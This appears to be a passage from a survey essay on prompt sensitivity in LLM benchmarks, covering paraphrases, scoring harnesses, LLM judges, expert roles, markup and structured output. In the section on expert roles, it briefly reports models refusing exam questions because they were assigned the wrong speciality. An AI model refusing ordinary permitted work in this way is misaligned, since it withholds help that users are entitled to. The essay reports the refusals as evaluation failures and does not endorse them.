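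Prompts that follow a provider's guide would form another, probably narrower set, which would differ from model to model. No published study seems to compare the distribution of scores over such prompts with the distribution over paraphrases or real users' prompts.

Some sets include prompts that hardly anyone would use. *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) combined 13 wordings of the instructions, 6 ways of labelling the options, 7 separators, 6 orders of the options and a choice of zero or five worked examples, for a total of 6,552 versions of each question. Over these versions, the accuracy of OLMo, a small open model, on 100 HellaSwag questions ranged from 1% to 99%. But one of the six orders puts the correct option first in every question. A model that always chose the first option would score 100% with that order, so part of the range may come from prompts that no sensible evaluator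 would write.

Other researchers select prompts for difficulty. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test built from families of five related prompts, kept a new variant only if at least one of seven models failed it. An average over such families would underestimate how well those models do with ordinary variations.

"Best" and "worst" can also mean something different. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, reworded the questions themselves, each in about 20 ways. Their worst-case score counts a question as correct only if the model answers the original and every rewording correctly. By this measure, the open model Phi-4 fell from 93.4% to 38.2% on school mathematics. A single style of wording would not necessarily lower its score that far. If a model had a 95% chance of answering each version correctly, independently of the others, it would score about 95% with any one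 wording but only 0.95²¹ ≈ 34% on the worst-case measure.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) offers a stricter rule for which prompts are interchangeable. They must share the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. This would exclude comparing a prompt that asks for reasoning with one that doesn't, which is sensible because evaluators should report that choice separately. It would arguably also exclude Lior and colleagues' mixing of letters and Roman numerals as option labels.

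None of these sets is right for every purpose. A company can sample prompts from its own customers, while a researcher comparing models may want a set that isn't specific to any product. Either way, reporting "71% on average over 50 machine paraphrases" instead of just "71% on average" lets others check the claim, because it describes the prompts, which may have determined the number.

### Cost, and whether a few prompts are enough

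Most evaluators can't afford to test every combination. Habba and colleagues used about 5,000 hours of GPU time, which would cost at least $25,000 on a commercial cloud service, and they tested only small open models. Mizrahi and colleagues left GPT-4 out of their study because running the full evaluation on it would have cost thousands of dollars. Lior and colleagues spent between $60 and $420 per commercially hosted model on three benchmarks. Models that write long reasoning before each answer would probably cost more to test.

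An evaluator who needs only the mean can avoid nearly all of the extra computation. Mizrahi and colleagues gave each question a randomly chosen paraphrase, so one pass through the questions sampled many prompts. They repeated this 20 times for a steadier estimate. This works because the mean doesn't require a separate score for each prompt.

Finding the best prompt takes more tests. Mizrahi and colleagues tried every paraphrase on 10 questions, the top 100 on 10 more, and the top 10 on the rest. With 175 paraphrases and 100 questions, this takes 3,550 tests instead of 17,500. However, the first round uses only 10 questions, so it could eliminate the best prompt by chance.

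Lior and colleagues propose a way to decide how many prompts are enough. The evaluator runs one inexpensive model with 100 prompts and treats the mean and variance over all 100 as the true values, then takes random subsets of different sizes and finds the smallest size that usually comes within 1 point of the full result. That size varied with the model and the benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B gave a safe estimate for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, so the trial can use a smaller model than the one being evaluated. But the method can't show that 100 prompts were too few, because any subset of the 100 must approach the full result as it grows.

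The number of prompts needed depends on how much a model's score varies between prompts. If the two invented models' five scores are typical of a larger set of prompts, the standard deviation between prompts is 1.6 points for A and 8.4 for B. The margin of error for a mean over n prompts is about 1.96 times the standard deviation divided by √n, so an evaluator would need around 10 prompts for A and 270 for B to estimate the mean to within 1 point. Five prompts are too few to establish A's 1-point lead on the mean, because the gap between the models varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 7 points. Establishing that lead would take about 190 prompts, even with unlimited questions under each prompt.

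The evidence conflicts on whether an evaluator could avoid this by choosing a few prompts well. Thakur and colleagues found that models largely agree on which kinds of rewording make them lose the most correct answers, which suggests that a small set of difficult rewordings could serve for many models. But Sclar and colleagues found that a format that suits one model may not suit another, and Maia Polo and colleagues found no templates that the models consistently did well with. These results may be compatible, because Thakur and colleagues changed the questions and the others changed the text around them. Still, five prompt templates that cover one model's range may miss another's worst case.

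A handful of varied prompts can still reveal that a comparison depends on the prompt. If model A leads B by 15 points with each of five quite different prompts, more prompts are unlikely to reverse the order. If the leader changes with the prompt, as in the invented example, the evaluator knows that a single score would have been misleading and can decide whether the comparison justifies a larger sample. A few prompts can't establish a worst case, because an untested prompt may produce a lower score.

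Sclar and colleagues accept that one format is enough for someone building a system who has found a format that works well in it. They ask researchers to report a range when comparing that system with other models or claiming that a model has a general ability.

Testing more prompts reduces only the error that varies from one prompt to the next. If the extraction rule rejects correct answers whenever a prompt leads the model to reply in full sentences, testing 100 prompts will give a precise distribution, but some of the scores will be too low, and part of the spread will come from the scoring rather than the model.

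## The case that scoring causes much of the sensitivity

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that scoring errors of this kind explain much of the sensitivity that earlier studies attributed to the models. Developers train chat models on instructions in many styles, so it would be surprising if a paraphrase badly impaired the models' performance. To test whether scoring was responsible, Hua and colleagues gave models the same questions in twelve prompt templates and compared conventional scoring with scoring by an LLM judge.

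They used four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral) and three API models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). GPT-4o wrote the templates by paraphrasing existing prompts. The multiple-choice templates differ in their wording, in whether the options have letters or digits, and in the reply format. For example, one specifies the reply "I have chosen option [choice]", and another just ends with "Response:". The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the two answers matched.

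The most striking change was on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma 2's accuracy under conventional scoring ran from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the mean was 90% and the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The paper's text also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, which is probably a mistake. Twelve scores with that range must have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points, and the paper's results table confirms the smaller figure.

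| Benchmark | Models compared | Rank correlation, conventional scoring | Rank correlation, LLM judge | Questions with the same mark under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | Llama 3.1 and 3 API | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | All 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
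| SimpleQA | All 7 | No rule available | 0.81 | 88% |

The correlations are averages over all pairs of templates. The last column comes from human markers, who checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark.

On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the conventional scoring rule can turn a difference in style into a difference in score, because it counts the words that the reply shares with the reference answer. If the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", one word in two matches and the reply gets half marks, whereas the judge gives it full marks. The twelve templates include imitations of a game show, a court deposition and a military briefing, which may well lead a model to phrase the same answer differently.

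The conventional method on the three multiple-choice benchmarks was likelihood scoring. With the template "I have chosen option [choice]", "I" is a likely first word, so the harness may be comparing options that are all improbable as the first word. The model could still have picked the right option if allowed to write the full sentence.

However, replacing likelihood scoring with a judge also lets the model write out its answer, and the improvement on ARC-Challenge could come mostly from that. Hua and colleagues could have separated the two effects by also marking the written answers with a good extraction rule. They did something close to this on MATH, where the judge and a rule that could recognise equivalent expressions both marked written solutions. The two methods gave equally stable rankings. This supports the claim that poor scoring creates sensitivity, but it also suggests that an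 evaluator can often fix the problem without a judge.

The improvement also appears in an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat from 2023, where scoring with the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised mean accuracy from 37% to 56%. But Hua and colleagues didn't rerun earlier experiments such as FormatSpread, so it's unknown how much of the wide spreads in those experiments came from scoring.

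### What remains under the judge

The rankings on GPQA Diamond were still unstable. With four models, swapping two neighbours gives a rank correlation of 0.8, so an average of 0.50 means that two templates typically disagreed about more than one pair. Adding the three API models raises the average to 0.90, probably because they outscore the small models on every template. An evaluator comparing models of similar strength should expect a correlation nearer 0.50. Some of the disagreement may arise because a few of the 198 questions can change the order of models with close scores.

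On 48% of the sampled GPQA questions, at least one template led Gemma 2 to a different result from the others. Agreement across all twelve templates is a demanding standard, like Thakur and colleagues' worst-case score. A model that departed from its usual result only 5% of the time would meet it on 54% of questions. The changes also largely cancel out in the total, so accuracy can stay steady. Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness. This is reasonable for a benchmark average, but less so when a safety evaluator wants to know whether a model can solve a particular problem.

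### Twenty-six ways to run the same questions

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) tested a wider range of set-ups on newer models. Twelve open-weight models answered 3,679 four-option questions from ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA in 26 configurations. Twenty-four configurations used generation scoring and combined four prompt formats with six orders of the options, and the other two used likelihood scoring. Gemma4-31b, which ranked highest in the standard configuration, scored anywhere from 31% to 89%.

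| How the prompt ends | Gemma4-31b's score | Models in first place |
|---|---|---|
| Options "A." to "D.", then "Answer with the letter only:" | 87–89% | Gemma4-31b in all six orders |
| Options "(A)" to "(D)", then "The correct option is" | 81–82% | Gemma4-31b in all six orders |
| Options "A)" to "D)", then "Your choice:" | 74–75% | Gemma4-31b in four orders, Qwen3-14b in two |
| Options "1." to "4.", then "Answer (1-4):" | 52% or lower in at least one order | Qwen3-14b in all six orders |
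| No options shown, then "Answer:", with likelihood scoring | Probably 31% at its lowest | Llama3.3-70b once, Mixtral-8x7b once |

Four models finished first in at least one configuration, but Llama3.3-70b won its configuration by only one question and Mixtral by three. Without likelihood scoring, only Gemma and Qwen finished first, and most of their wins were clear. Gemma's 16 wins had a median margin of 181.5 questions, and Qwen's eight had a median margin of 98.5.

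Much of Gemma's 58-point spread also remains under generation scoring alone, where its scores differed by at least 36 points. Parupudi doesn't give Gemma's two likelihood scores directly, but Gemma ranked ninth and tenth on them, and its score with digits and the original option order was at least 41%. Its lowest score, 31%, therefore almost certainly came from likelihood scoring, which would have added at most 22 points to the spread.

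Parupudi concludes that the scoring method matters most. On average, the models got 75% of the questions right in the standard configuration. They got 60% right in all six option orders, 40% in all four prompt formats, and 31% under the standard generation prompt and both likelihood prompts. Changing the scoring method caused the largest drop for nine of the twelve models.

But the likelihood prompts also leave out the answer options, which changes the task. Biderman and colleagues changed the prompt in the same way when they compared the cloze and MMLU formats. Parupudi's 31% therefore measures the combined effect of a new scoring method and a new prompt, so it doesn't show that scoring alone matters more than format.

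Scoring may still account for much of the spread between the generation formats. The harness stopped each reply after eight tokens, so a model that began with an explanation might never reach its answer, and it marked the reply wrong if a simple rule found no letter or digit. The letter rule also converted the reply to capitals before looking for a separate A, B, C or D, so it could count the article "a" as option A. Gemma may have chosen more wrong options when they were labelled with digits, or it may have answered in a form that the harness couldn't read. Parupudi doesn't separate wrong answers from unreadable ones, though the released data include a count of unreadable replies for each question.

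The paper makes a stronger claim about rankings, which is that neighbouring models are tied on the questions both answer consistently, meaning right in all 26 configurations or wrong in all 26. But Gemma4-31b got only about 4% of the questions right in every configuration, and just 75 questions were left for comparing it with the second-placed model. A tie on so few questions is weak evidence about whether one model is better, and Parupudi explicitly rejects the conclusion that the models are equally capable.

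### How strict rules lose correct answers

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured how many written answers rule-based scoring marks incorrectly. They ran 36 open models on 15 tasks and asked them to end with a line of the form "Final answer: [answer]". They then compared the rule-based marks with those of an LLM judge, which agreed with human markers 97.5% of the time. They separated parsing failures, where the rule can't find an answer, from matching failures, where it finds the answer but doesn't recognise it as correct.

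Qwen-3 32B lost 23.8 points on multiple-choice questions and fell about 18 places among the 36 models. Parsing caused only half a point of that loss. The rule nearly always found the answer but required an exact match, which would reject, for instance, a correct letter followed by the option's text. Llama-3 70B lost 30.4 points on mathematics, nearly all through parsing. Gemma-3 27B lost nothing on multiple choice, so it rose about five places without answering any more questions correctly.

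*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on an open model, found a similar reversal on MMLU. Gemma-3-27B scored higher than Qwen-3-32B under rule-based marking, but lower when an LLM judge or humans marked the answers.

Each of these comparisons applied one scoring rule to written answers, and a better rule might have avoided most of the losses. In *ABCD*, the main extraction rules could extract an answer from about 98% of most models' replies to MMLU-Pro, so failures on the rest could hardly produce a 36-point spread. The dispute is therefore partly about which harness is meant, since scoring causes much less sensitivity in a careful one.

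### Models available only through an API

Parupudi didn't test any proprietary models, so the 31–89% range isn't direct evidence about Claude or GPT-6.2. Likelihood scoring can't widen the spread for GPT-6.2, because its API doesn't return log-probabilities. The eight-token limit would make little sense for a model that thinks before it answers.

Mistakes in parsing and matching can affect any model that writes its answers, including one behind an API. But there is little evidence that they cause large prompt effects in API models. On multiple-choice questions, Hua and colleagues scored the three API models only with the judge, so there are no conventional scores to compare with the judge's. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the standard deviation across templates on ARC-Challenge was 0.5 points or less for all three. The models were stable on this easy test, where they scored 94% to 96%, but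 the result doesn't show that the judge made them stable. Better scoring also won't remove every prompt effect. Typing errors in *Brittlebench*, for example, lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.5, an API model.

### Judges have prompts too

An LLM judge also needs instructions, and their wording may affect its verdicts. When Hua and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, the average score of six models changed by no more than 0.2 points. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose standard deviation across templates was 2.0 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o mini judged them. Hua and colleagues didn't report testing different wordings of the judge's instructions.

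*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, which used judge prompts from established evaluations and four paraphrases of each, with five judge models on 12 datasets. Agreement was measured with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Repeating the same prompt five times gave 0.89, but using five different wordings gave an average of 0.40. Ten people who followed the same variety of instructions reached 0.80.

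When the judge compared an answer with a reference, average agreement was 0.47, but it was 0.85 with GPT-oss-120B as the judge and only 0.20 with Qwen3-VL. Rewording also changed which model looked best. On SQuAD v2, a reading test, the judge ranked four models with each wording. The average Kendall's tau, another measure of rank correlation, was only 0.18, and models changed position in 43.3% of the comparisons between wordings. Each ranking used 100 answers, so the models may have been too close to separate reliably. But on one set of everyday conversations, all the wordings gave the same ranking.

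These results are a serious reason for caution about rating scales, but they probably overstate the problem for Hua and colleagues' judge, which only had to decide whether two answers matched. Subasic and colleagues asked for a correctness rating from 1 to 5. Fleiss' kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement, even though a benchmark might count both as correct. The paraphrases also aren't perfectly equivalent. One omits the instruction that an answer must not contradict the reference, and mentions contradictions only in its description of the lowest rating.

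In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges two wordings of each request and compared each judge's consistency with its consistency when it received the same wording twice. Rewording reduced consistency by 5.7 percentage points when judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on whether a statement was true, and by 18.1 points when they rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. On the yes-or-no task, the loss was 1.6 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 3.0 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 11.4 for Llama 3 8B. The judges had no reference answer and had to know the facts themselves, so checking a reply against a reference may well be more stable.

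Bellibatlu and colleagues reply to Hua and colleagues that replacing a rule with a judge leaves open how stable the judge is. If rewording the judge's instructions changes 5 verdicts in 100, a model's score could move by as much as 5 points or stay the same, depending on whether the changes cancel out. A small spread across prompt templates wouldn't reveal the problem, because an evaluator normally uses the same judge instructions for every template, and instructions that are too strict may lower all the scores together.

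The evaluator can try several wordings of the judge's prompt, as with the benchmark prompt. On one dataset, averaging the ratings from five wordings raised their correlation with human ratings from 0.42 to 0.54. A rule that required more than half of the wordings to agree reached 0.63, but apparently because it left out the disputed cases, which are likely to be the hardest.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small classifier of about 210 million parameters that receives only the question, the reference and the reply, so there are no judging instructions to reword. On MMLU it agreed with their reference marks 98.5% of the time, compared with 88.1% for the rules. However, it learned from about a million marks from a single LLM judge and may have picked up that judge's errors.

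### Is ignoring the format a failing of the model?

Some evaluators have defended strict rules by arguing that a capable model should be able to follow a format. In October 2024, a user named ChuckMcSneed asked in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct* why that model had such a low mathematics score on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The maintainers explained that it hadn't used the expected ending, which was "The final answer is", followed by the answer and "I hope it is correct." The worked examples in the prompt all ended this way. The maintainers said that the test measured both mathematics and the ability to learn from examples, and that a highly capable model should manage both, but that they might relax the rule.

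Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the company replaced its leaderboard's maths-scoring program with a more flexible one and rescored all 3,751 models. The old program gave no credit for "So it's 1/9" because it lacked the required closing words, and it treated 0.333333 as different from 1/3. After the change, the average score rose by 4.66 points and the top 20 changed substantially. Qwen models' scores more than doubled. DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled, largely because they usually put their answers in a mathematical box that the old program couldn't parse.

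Whether the model or the scoring is at fault depends partly on what the prompt asked for. A model that writes "1.000" for one thousand in German has made no mistake, but *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes an extraction rule for multilingual mathematics that would read this answer as 1, because it treats the point as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. The leaderboard's closing sentence is a less clear case, because the examples showed the format but a model could reasonably take them as guidance on the mathematics. If a prompt explicitly asks for one letter and the model writes a paragraph, it has failed to follow an instruction, which can break a customer's software even if the answer is right.

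That failure still shouldn't lower a score for mathematics or physics. A model that solves every problem but always boxes its answers would score zero under the old leaderboard rule. Under METR's guidelines, this would count as a spurious failure, because a developer could fix it for nearly every task with one easy change to the program that reads the replies. The size of the penalty also depends on arbitrary details of the rule. In Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, Qwen-3 4B lost 3.2 points and the larger Qwen-3 32B lost 23.8, which is hard to explain by a general difference in how well they follow instructions.

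Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues accept that keeping to a format is an important skill, but argue that it shouldn't affect the measurement of unrelated skills. *EuroLLM-22B* suggests testing it separately, as the instruction-following benchmark IFEval does. An evaluator can also use the same run to report both the percentage of answers that are correct in any form and the percentage that follow the requested format. A researcher comparing models' knowledge of physics needs the first figure. A company whose software will read the replies needs both, and should measure both with the format instruction it plans to use.

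## Does the providers' advice raise accuracy?

Researchers can test a prompting recommendation by asking a model the same questions with and without it and counting the correct answers. A group at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School did this in four *Prompting Science Reports*, on politeness and answer formats, chain-of-thought prompting, threats and offers of tips, and expert roles. Others have tested markup (symbols that label the parts of a text) and requests for replies that software can read. The guides seldom promise better accuracy, so most of these tests check what a reader might assume from the advice rather than a provider's claim.

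### Politeness and answer formats

For the first report, Meincke and colleagues tried four prompts on GPQA Diamond with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, asking each question 100 times per prompt. The baseline prompt ended with an instruction to write "The correct answer is" followed by the model's choice. Another prompt left out that instruction. The last two opened with "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question".

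Politeness made no consistent difference. The researchers compared the polite and commanding prompts on two models by three standards, counting a question as passed if the model answered it correctly in all 100 runs, in at least 90, or in at least 51. One of the six comparisons was statistically significant. By the 51-run standard, GPT-4o mini's pass rate was 6.6 percentage points higher with the polite prompt. GPT-4o's was 4 points lower, a difference that chance could explain.

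All the providers advise developers to specify the format of the answer, and this advice had a clearer effect. Removing the format request lowered the share of questions answered correctly every time by 8.6 points for GPT-4o and 12.1 points for GPT-4o mini. By the 51-run standard, however, the two models' scores changed by only 1.5 points, in opposite directions. The request made the results more consistent without helping either model answer more questions correctly most of the time.

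Scoring may explain part of this. If a harness misses the answer in 1% of correct replies, a question that the model always solves has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance of passing the 100-run standard but is almost certain to pass the 51-run standard. Meincke and colleagues don't describe how they extracted answers from replies without the requested phrase. On the strictest standard, the polite and commanding prompts also scored below the baseline, by about as much as the unformatted prompt did. These prompts probably lacked the format request too, although the report mentions only their new openings.

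### How one question can swing by 60 points

Politeness has a small effect on average but can have a large effect on single questions. GPT-4o's success rate on one question differed by 61 points between the polite and commanding prompts. On another, it differed by 63 points in the opposite direction.

The average barely moves because these changes cancel out. If dᵢ is the change on question i, then

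average change = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₉₈) / 198

Meincke and colleagues list the ten questions that changed most in each direction, each by 22 to 63 points. The ten that favoured one opening would raise its average by 1.6 points, and the ten that favoured the other would lower that average by 2.0. Together, the 20 questions would shift the average by only 0.4 points.

Some of the smaller swings may be due to chance. All 20 are significant at the 1% level, but about two of 198 questions would be even if the opening had no effect. A gap of 60 points over 100 runs is far too large to be chance. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so if GPT-4o was nearly undecided between two lines of reasoning, a different opening could have switched most of its runs from one to the other. An opening unrelated to physics or chemistry would make the right answer more likely on some questions and less likely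 on others.

These swings also limit how precisely the test can measure an average effect. If the questions are a sample from a larger pool, the 20 listed changes alone give the average a standard error of √(Σdᵢ²)/198, or about 0.85 points. The data therefore can't rule out a benefit of about a point from either opening. The swings also show why a demonstration on one question is poor evidence for a prompting trick, since someone who tries enough questions will find one where the trick raises accuracy dramatically.

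### Step-by-step instructions

Anthropic now recommends chain-of-thought prompting mainly for models with thinking turned off, and the second Wharton report supports this. According to Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights*, models that don't reason by default improved modestly on average, while reasoning models gained only marginally and took 20–80% longer. The HELM results fit this pattern, since o3 Mini, the only reasoning model in that study, gained nothing from chain-of-thought prompting.

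The models without built-in reasoning also gave more variable answers when asked to reason. Suppose such a model normally answers one question correctly in all 100 runs and another in 10. With the instruction to reason, it gets the first right 92 times and the second 60 times. Its average rises from 55% to 76%, but it no longer gets the first question right every time. The instruction would help a user who wants as many correct answers as possible, but could harm one who needs a correct answer every time.

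For an evaluator in late 2026, this advice is mostly something to remove from prompt templates. A template that still says "think step by step" will probably make a model that reasons anyway slower and more expensive to run, with little or no gain in accuracy.

### Threats, tips and expert roles

Users have long claimed that models work harder when offered money or threatened, though the providers' guides don't give this advice. The third Wharton report found no significant improvement from either approach on difficult benchmarks. Accuracy on single questions again changed dramatically, but the researchers found no reliable way to predict which questions would benefit from which prompt, so nobody can use these changes to raise accuracy. Picking the best threat or tip for each question after seeing the marks would be using the answer key.

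The fourth report tested expert roles, which the guides do recommend in some form. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own publication, describes tests of six models on nearly 200 PhD-level questions from one benchmark and 300 similarly demanding ones from another, covering science, engineering and law. The roles included an expert in the question's subject, an expert in a different subject, a layperson and a child. The expert roles usually did no better than a prompt with no role. The few gains were small and limited to particular models, and matching the expert to the subject made little difference.

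Telling the models to answer as a toddler lowered accuracy in four of the six, so roles did have an effect. A role can apparently keep a model from using knowledge it has, but it can't add knowledge that the model lacks. A model presumably also answers exam questions as accurately as it can without being called an expert.

Roles can also cause refusals. Models given the wrong speciality sometimes declined to answer, citing a lack of expertise, in some cases in more than 10 of 25 attempts. GPQA covers biology, physics and chemistry, so an evaluator who put "You are a world-class physics expert" in front of every question could lower a model's score this way. METR would class such refusals as spurious failures, because deleting one sentence fixes them.

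These results are evidence against the popular version of the providers' advice, that telling a model it is an expert makes it more capable. Knowledge at Wharton presents them as evidence against the guidance from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic themselves, but Anthropic's guide recommends a role to focus behaviour and tone. Lennart Meincke, one of the report's authors, agrees that roles are "still immensely useful" for shaping a response.

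### Markup in prompts and documents

Anthropic prefers prompts laid out with XML tags, OpenAI prefers Markdown with XML, and Google prefers plain prefixes. If these preferences reflect what suits each provider's own models, the best layout should differ from model to model.

In *Prompt Orchestration Markup Language*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with POML, a language they built to separate a prompt's content from its layout. They could generate 73,926 styles from one prompt for answering questions about tables. They sampled 100 of these and tried each on 283 questions with eight inexpensive models. The styles differed in the markup of the whole prompt, the format of the table inside it, and details such as captions and the layout of examples. The formats included XML, Markdown, HTML (the tags used in web pages), JSON (named data fields) and CSV (values separated by commas).

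| Model | Accuracy, worst to best style | Markup of the best prompt | Table format with the highest average | Stability of the styles' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 13.8–55.5% | XML | CSV | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 68.2–82.3% | Markdown | HTML | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.7–83.0% | HTML | XML | 0.31 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.0–61.8% | Markdown | Markdown | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.2–75.3% | Markdown | JSON | 0.47 |
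| Llama 3 70B | 15.2–65.7% | Markdown | Markdown | 0.61 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 17.7–48.1% | Markdown | XML | 0.85 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.7–32.2% | JSON | CSV | 0.93 |

The last column shows the average rank correlation between the styles' rankings on different random subsets of the questions. A high value means that the same styles tended to do well across subsets.

Claude 3 Haiku's best prompt used XML, consistent with Anthropic's advice, and both OpenAI models did best with Markdown. But each result is based on a single prompt that also differed from the others in many details. Haiku's best prompt put the table in HTML, even though CSV tables scored highest on average for that model.

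The three models that scored highest were also the least sensitive to style, and the ranking of styles was least stable for them. Much of Gemini's 11-point range may be noise. If all 100 styles were equally good and their results on each question had a correlation of 0.5, the best and worst would still differ by roughly 8 points on 283 questions. Noise can't explain the much wider ranges of the older models. Some of their lowest scores may come from replies that the scoring program couldn't match, since a model that answers 62% of the questions correctly in one layout can probably still read tables in another.

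Studies of newer models have mostly found that how a table is formatted has a small effect on accuracy. *LTEM* (2026) changed five details, including how a table marks merged cells and headers, and tested each change on GPT-5 with 264 to 400 questions. The largest difference was 1.8 points, and none was significant. *Questionnaire meets LLM* (2025) compared six formats for survey data on GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. No format was best for every kind of question, and plain text was competitive with HTML, JSON and XML. In *TeleTables* (2026), a benchmark of telecommunications tables, most models did best with HTML, but Markdown was competitive and used 42% fewer tokens.

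*OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark from the data company Databricks, makes agents search nearly a century of US Treasury bulletins. HTML tables generally led to slightly more correct answers than Markdown tables. But the benchmark has only 133 questions, so an agent that scores 50% has a standard error of 4.3 points, and a slight advantage for any one model is weak evidence. The software that converted the original pages to text mattered far more, because it can misread numbers. Average accuracy ranged from 31.1% to 50.4% across three such programs, and Databricks' own did best.

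Layout can still matter when a prompt is very long or contains many rules. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) wrote facts about thousands of invented planetary systems, guilds and creatures in four formats (Markdown, plain text, prose and tables) and asked five models to recall them. Up to about 64,000 tokens, every model recalled nearly all the facts in every format. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 recalled 38% of the facts from plain text and 82–87% from the other formats. At 512,000 tokens, however, Claude Sonnet 5 recalled more from plain text (87%) than from Markdown or prose (67% each).

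Each of these figures comes from 20 questions asked three times, so Sonnet 5's 20-point gap amounts to about four questions. Haiku's 48-point gap is harder to attribute to the small sample. Three-quarters of Sonnet 5's wrong answers with Markdown at that length were statements that the information was insufficient, so the layout may have changed how often the model attempted an answer more than its ability to find the fact.

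Eliav also gave the models between 10 and 160 rules for writing an essay. No model reliably followed more rules in Markdown than in plain text. With 80 rules, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 11 to 15 points lower when the rules were written as prose or a table than when they were in plain text, and its replies to the prose and table prompts often contained leftover reasoning instead of an essay. The other four models stayed within 2.5 points of their plain-text results. An evaluator who tested only one model could have concluded that layout is irrelevant or that it's critical, depending on the model.

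### XML tags on current Claude models

No published study appears to have compared XML tags with another layout on Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 or any other current Claude flagship. Eliav tested Sonnet 5 but did not test XML tags.

The closest test is in *PromptPack* (2026), which describes a system that labels batches of items for online recommendations. Its developers replaced the XML tags around the items with a numbered list and kept the other instructions the same. They tested models including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and concluded that highly capable models don't strictly need XML to maintain accuracy. The exception was GPT-4.1 nano, a smaller model, whose AUC rose from 0.580 to 0.654 with XML, but only in a complex set-up that combined several passes over the data. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a relevant item above an irrelevant one, so random guessing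 scores 0.5.) The developers kept the tags for all models because numbered tags let their software match each label to its item when replies arrive incomplete or out of order.

XML can also make results worse. Yu, Mathew and Wang (2026), in *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing*, describe a system that uses an open-weight model to draft bids for public contracts. When they converted one instruction file from prose to nested XML, an LLM judge found that 15 of 31 drafts properly answered the question, down from 23. More drafts opened by restating the customer's requirements. Yu and colleagues suggest that the tags, which named the customer first, made the customer the most obvious subject for an opening sentence.

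This test used only one model, which wasn't Claude, and with 31 drafts the difference is about as large as chance could plausibly produce. The file also used tags to split the instructions into many small labelled facts, whereas Anthropic mainly suggests tags for separating instructions, examples and documents from one another. Yu and colleagues report that markup helped the same system read documents, but some of their comparisons changed more than the layout. One also replaced a simple lookup in code with a model's judgement.

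A question like the one about the two quantum states has little for tags to separate, so a large effect would be surprising. An evaluator could find out for one model by running GPQA Diamond 25 times with tags and 25 times without, which takes 9,900 requests. A benchmark with long documents would test the advice better, because a model might confuse the documents with the instructions.

### Asking for a structured reply

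Evaluators who can no longer prefill an answer may turn to structured outputs. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measures how requiring a format affects performance. It defines the tax as a model's performance when it answers freely minus its performance when it has to use JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX (a markup language for scientific documents).

The study tested ten models on GPQA Diamond, 500 competition mathematics problems and 500 logic puzzles, with the models' separate thinking phase turned off. In some runs the prompt only requested the output format, and in others the software also enforced it by blocking every token that would break its rules. The table gives the average change in accuracy across the three benchmarks.

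| Model | Free answer | Change when requested | Change when enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
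| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

All six open-weight models and GPT-5 nano lost accuracy. The three newer API models lost none on average when the prompt only requested a format. The effect also depended on the benchmark, with 41 of 48 comparisons for open-weight models significant in mathematics but only 7 of 48 on GPQA.

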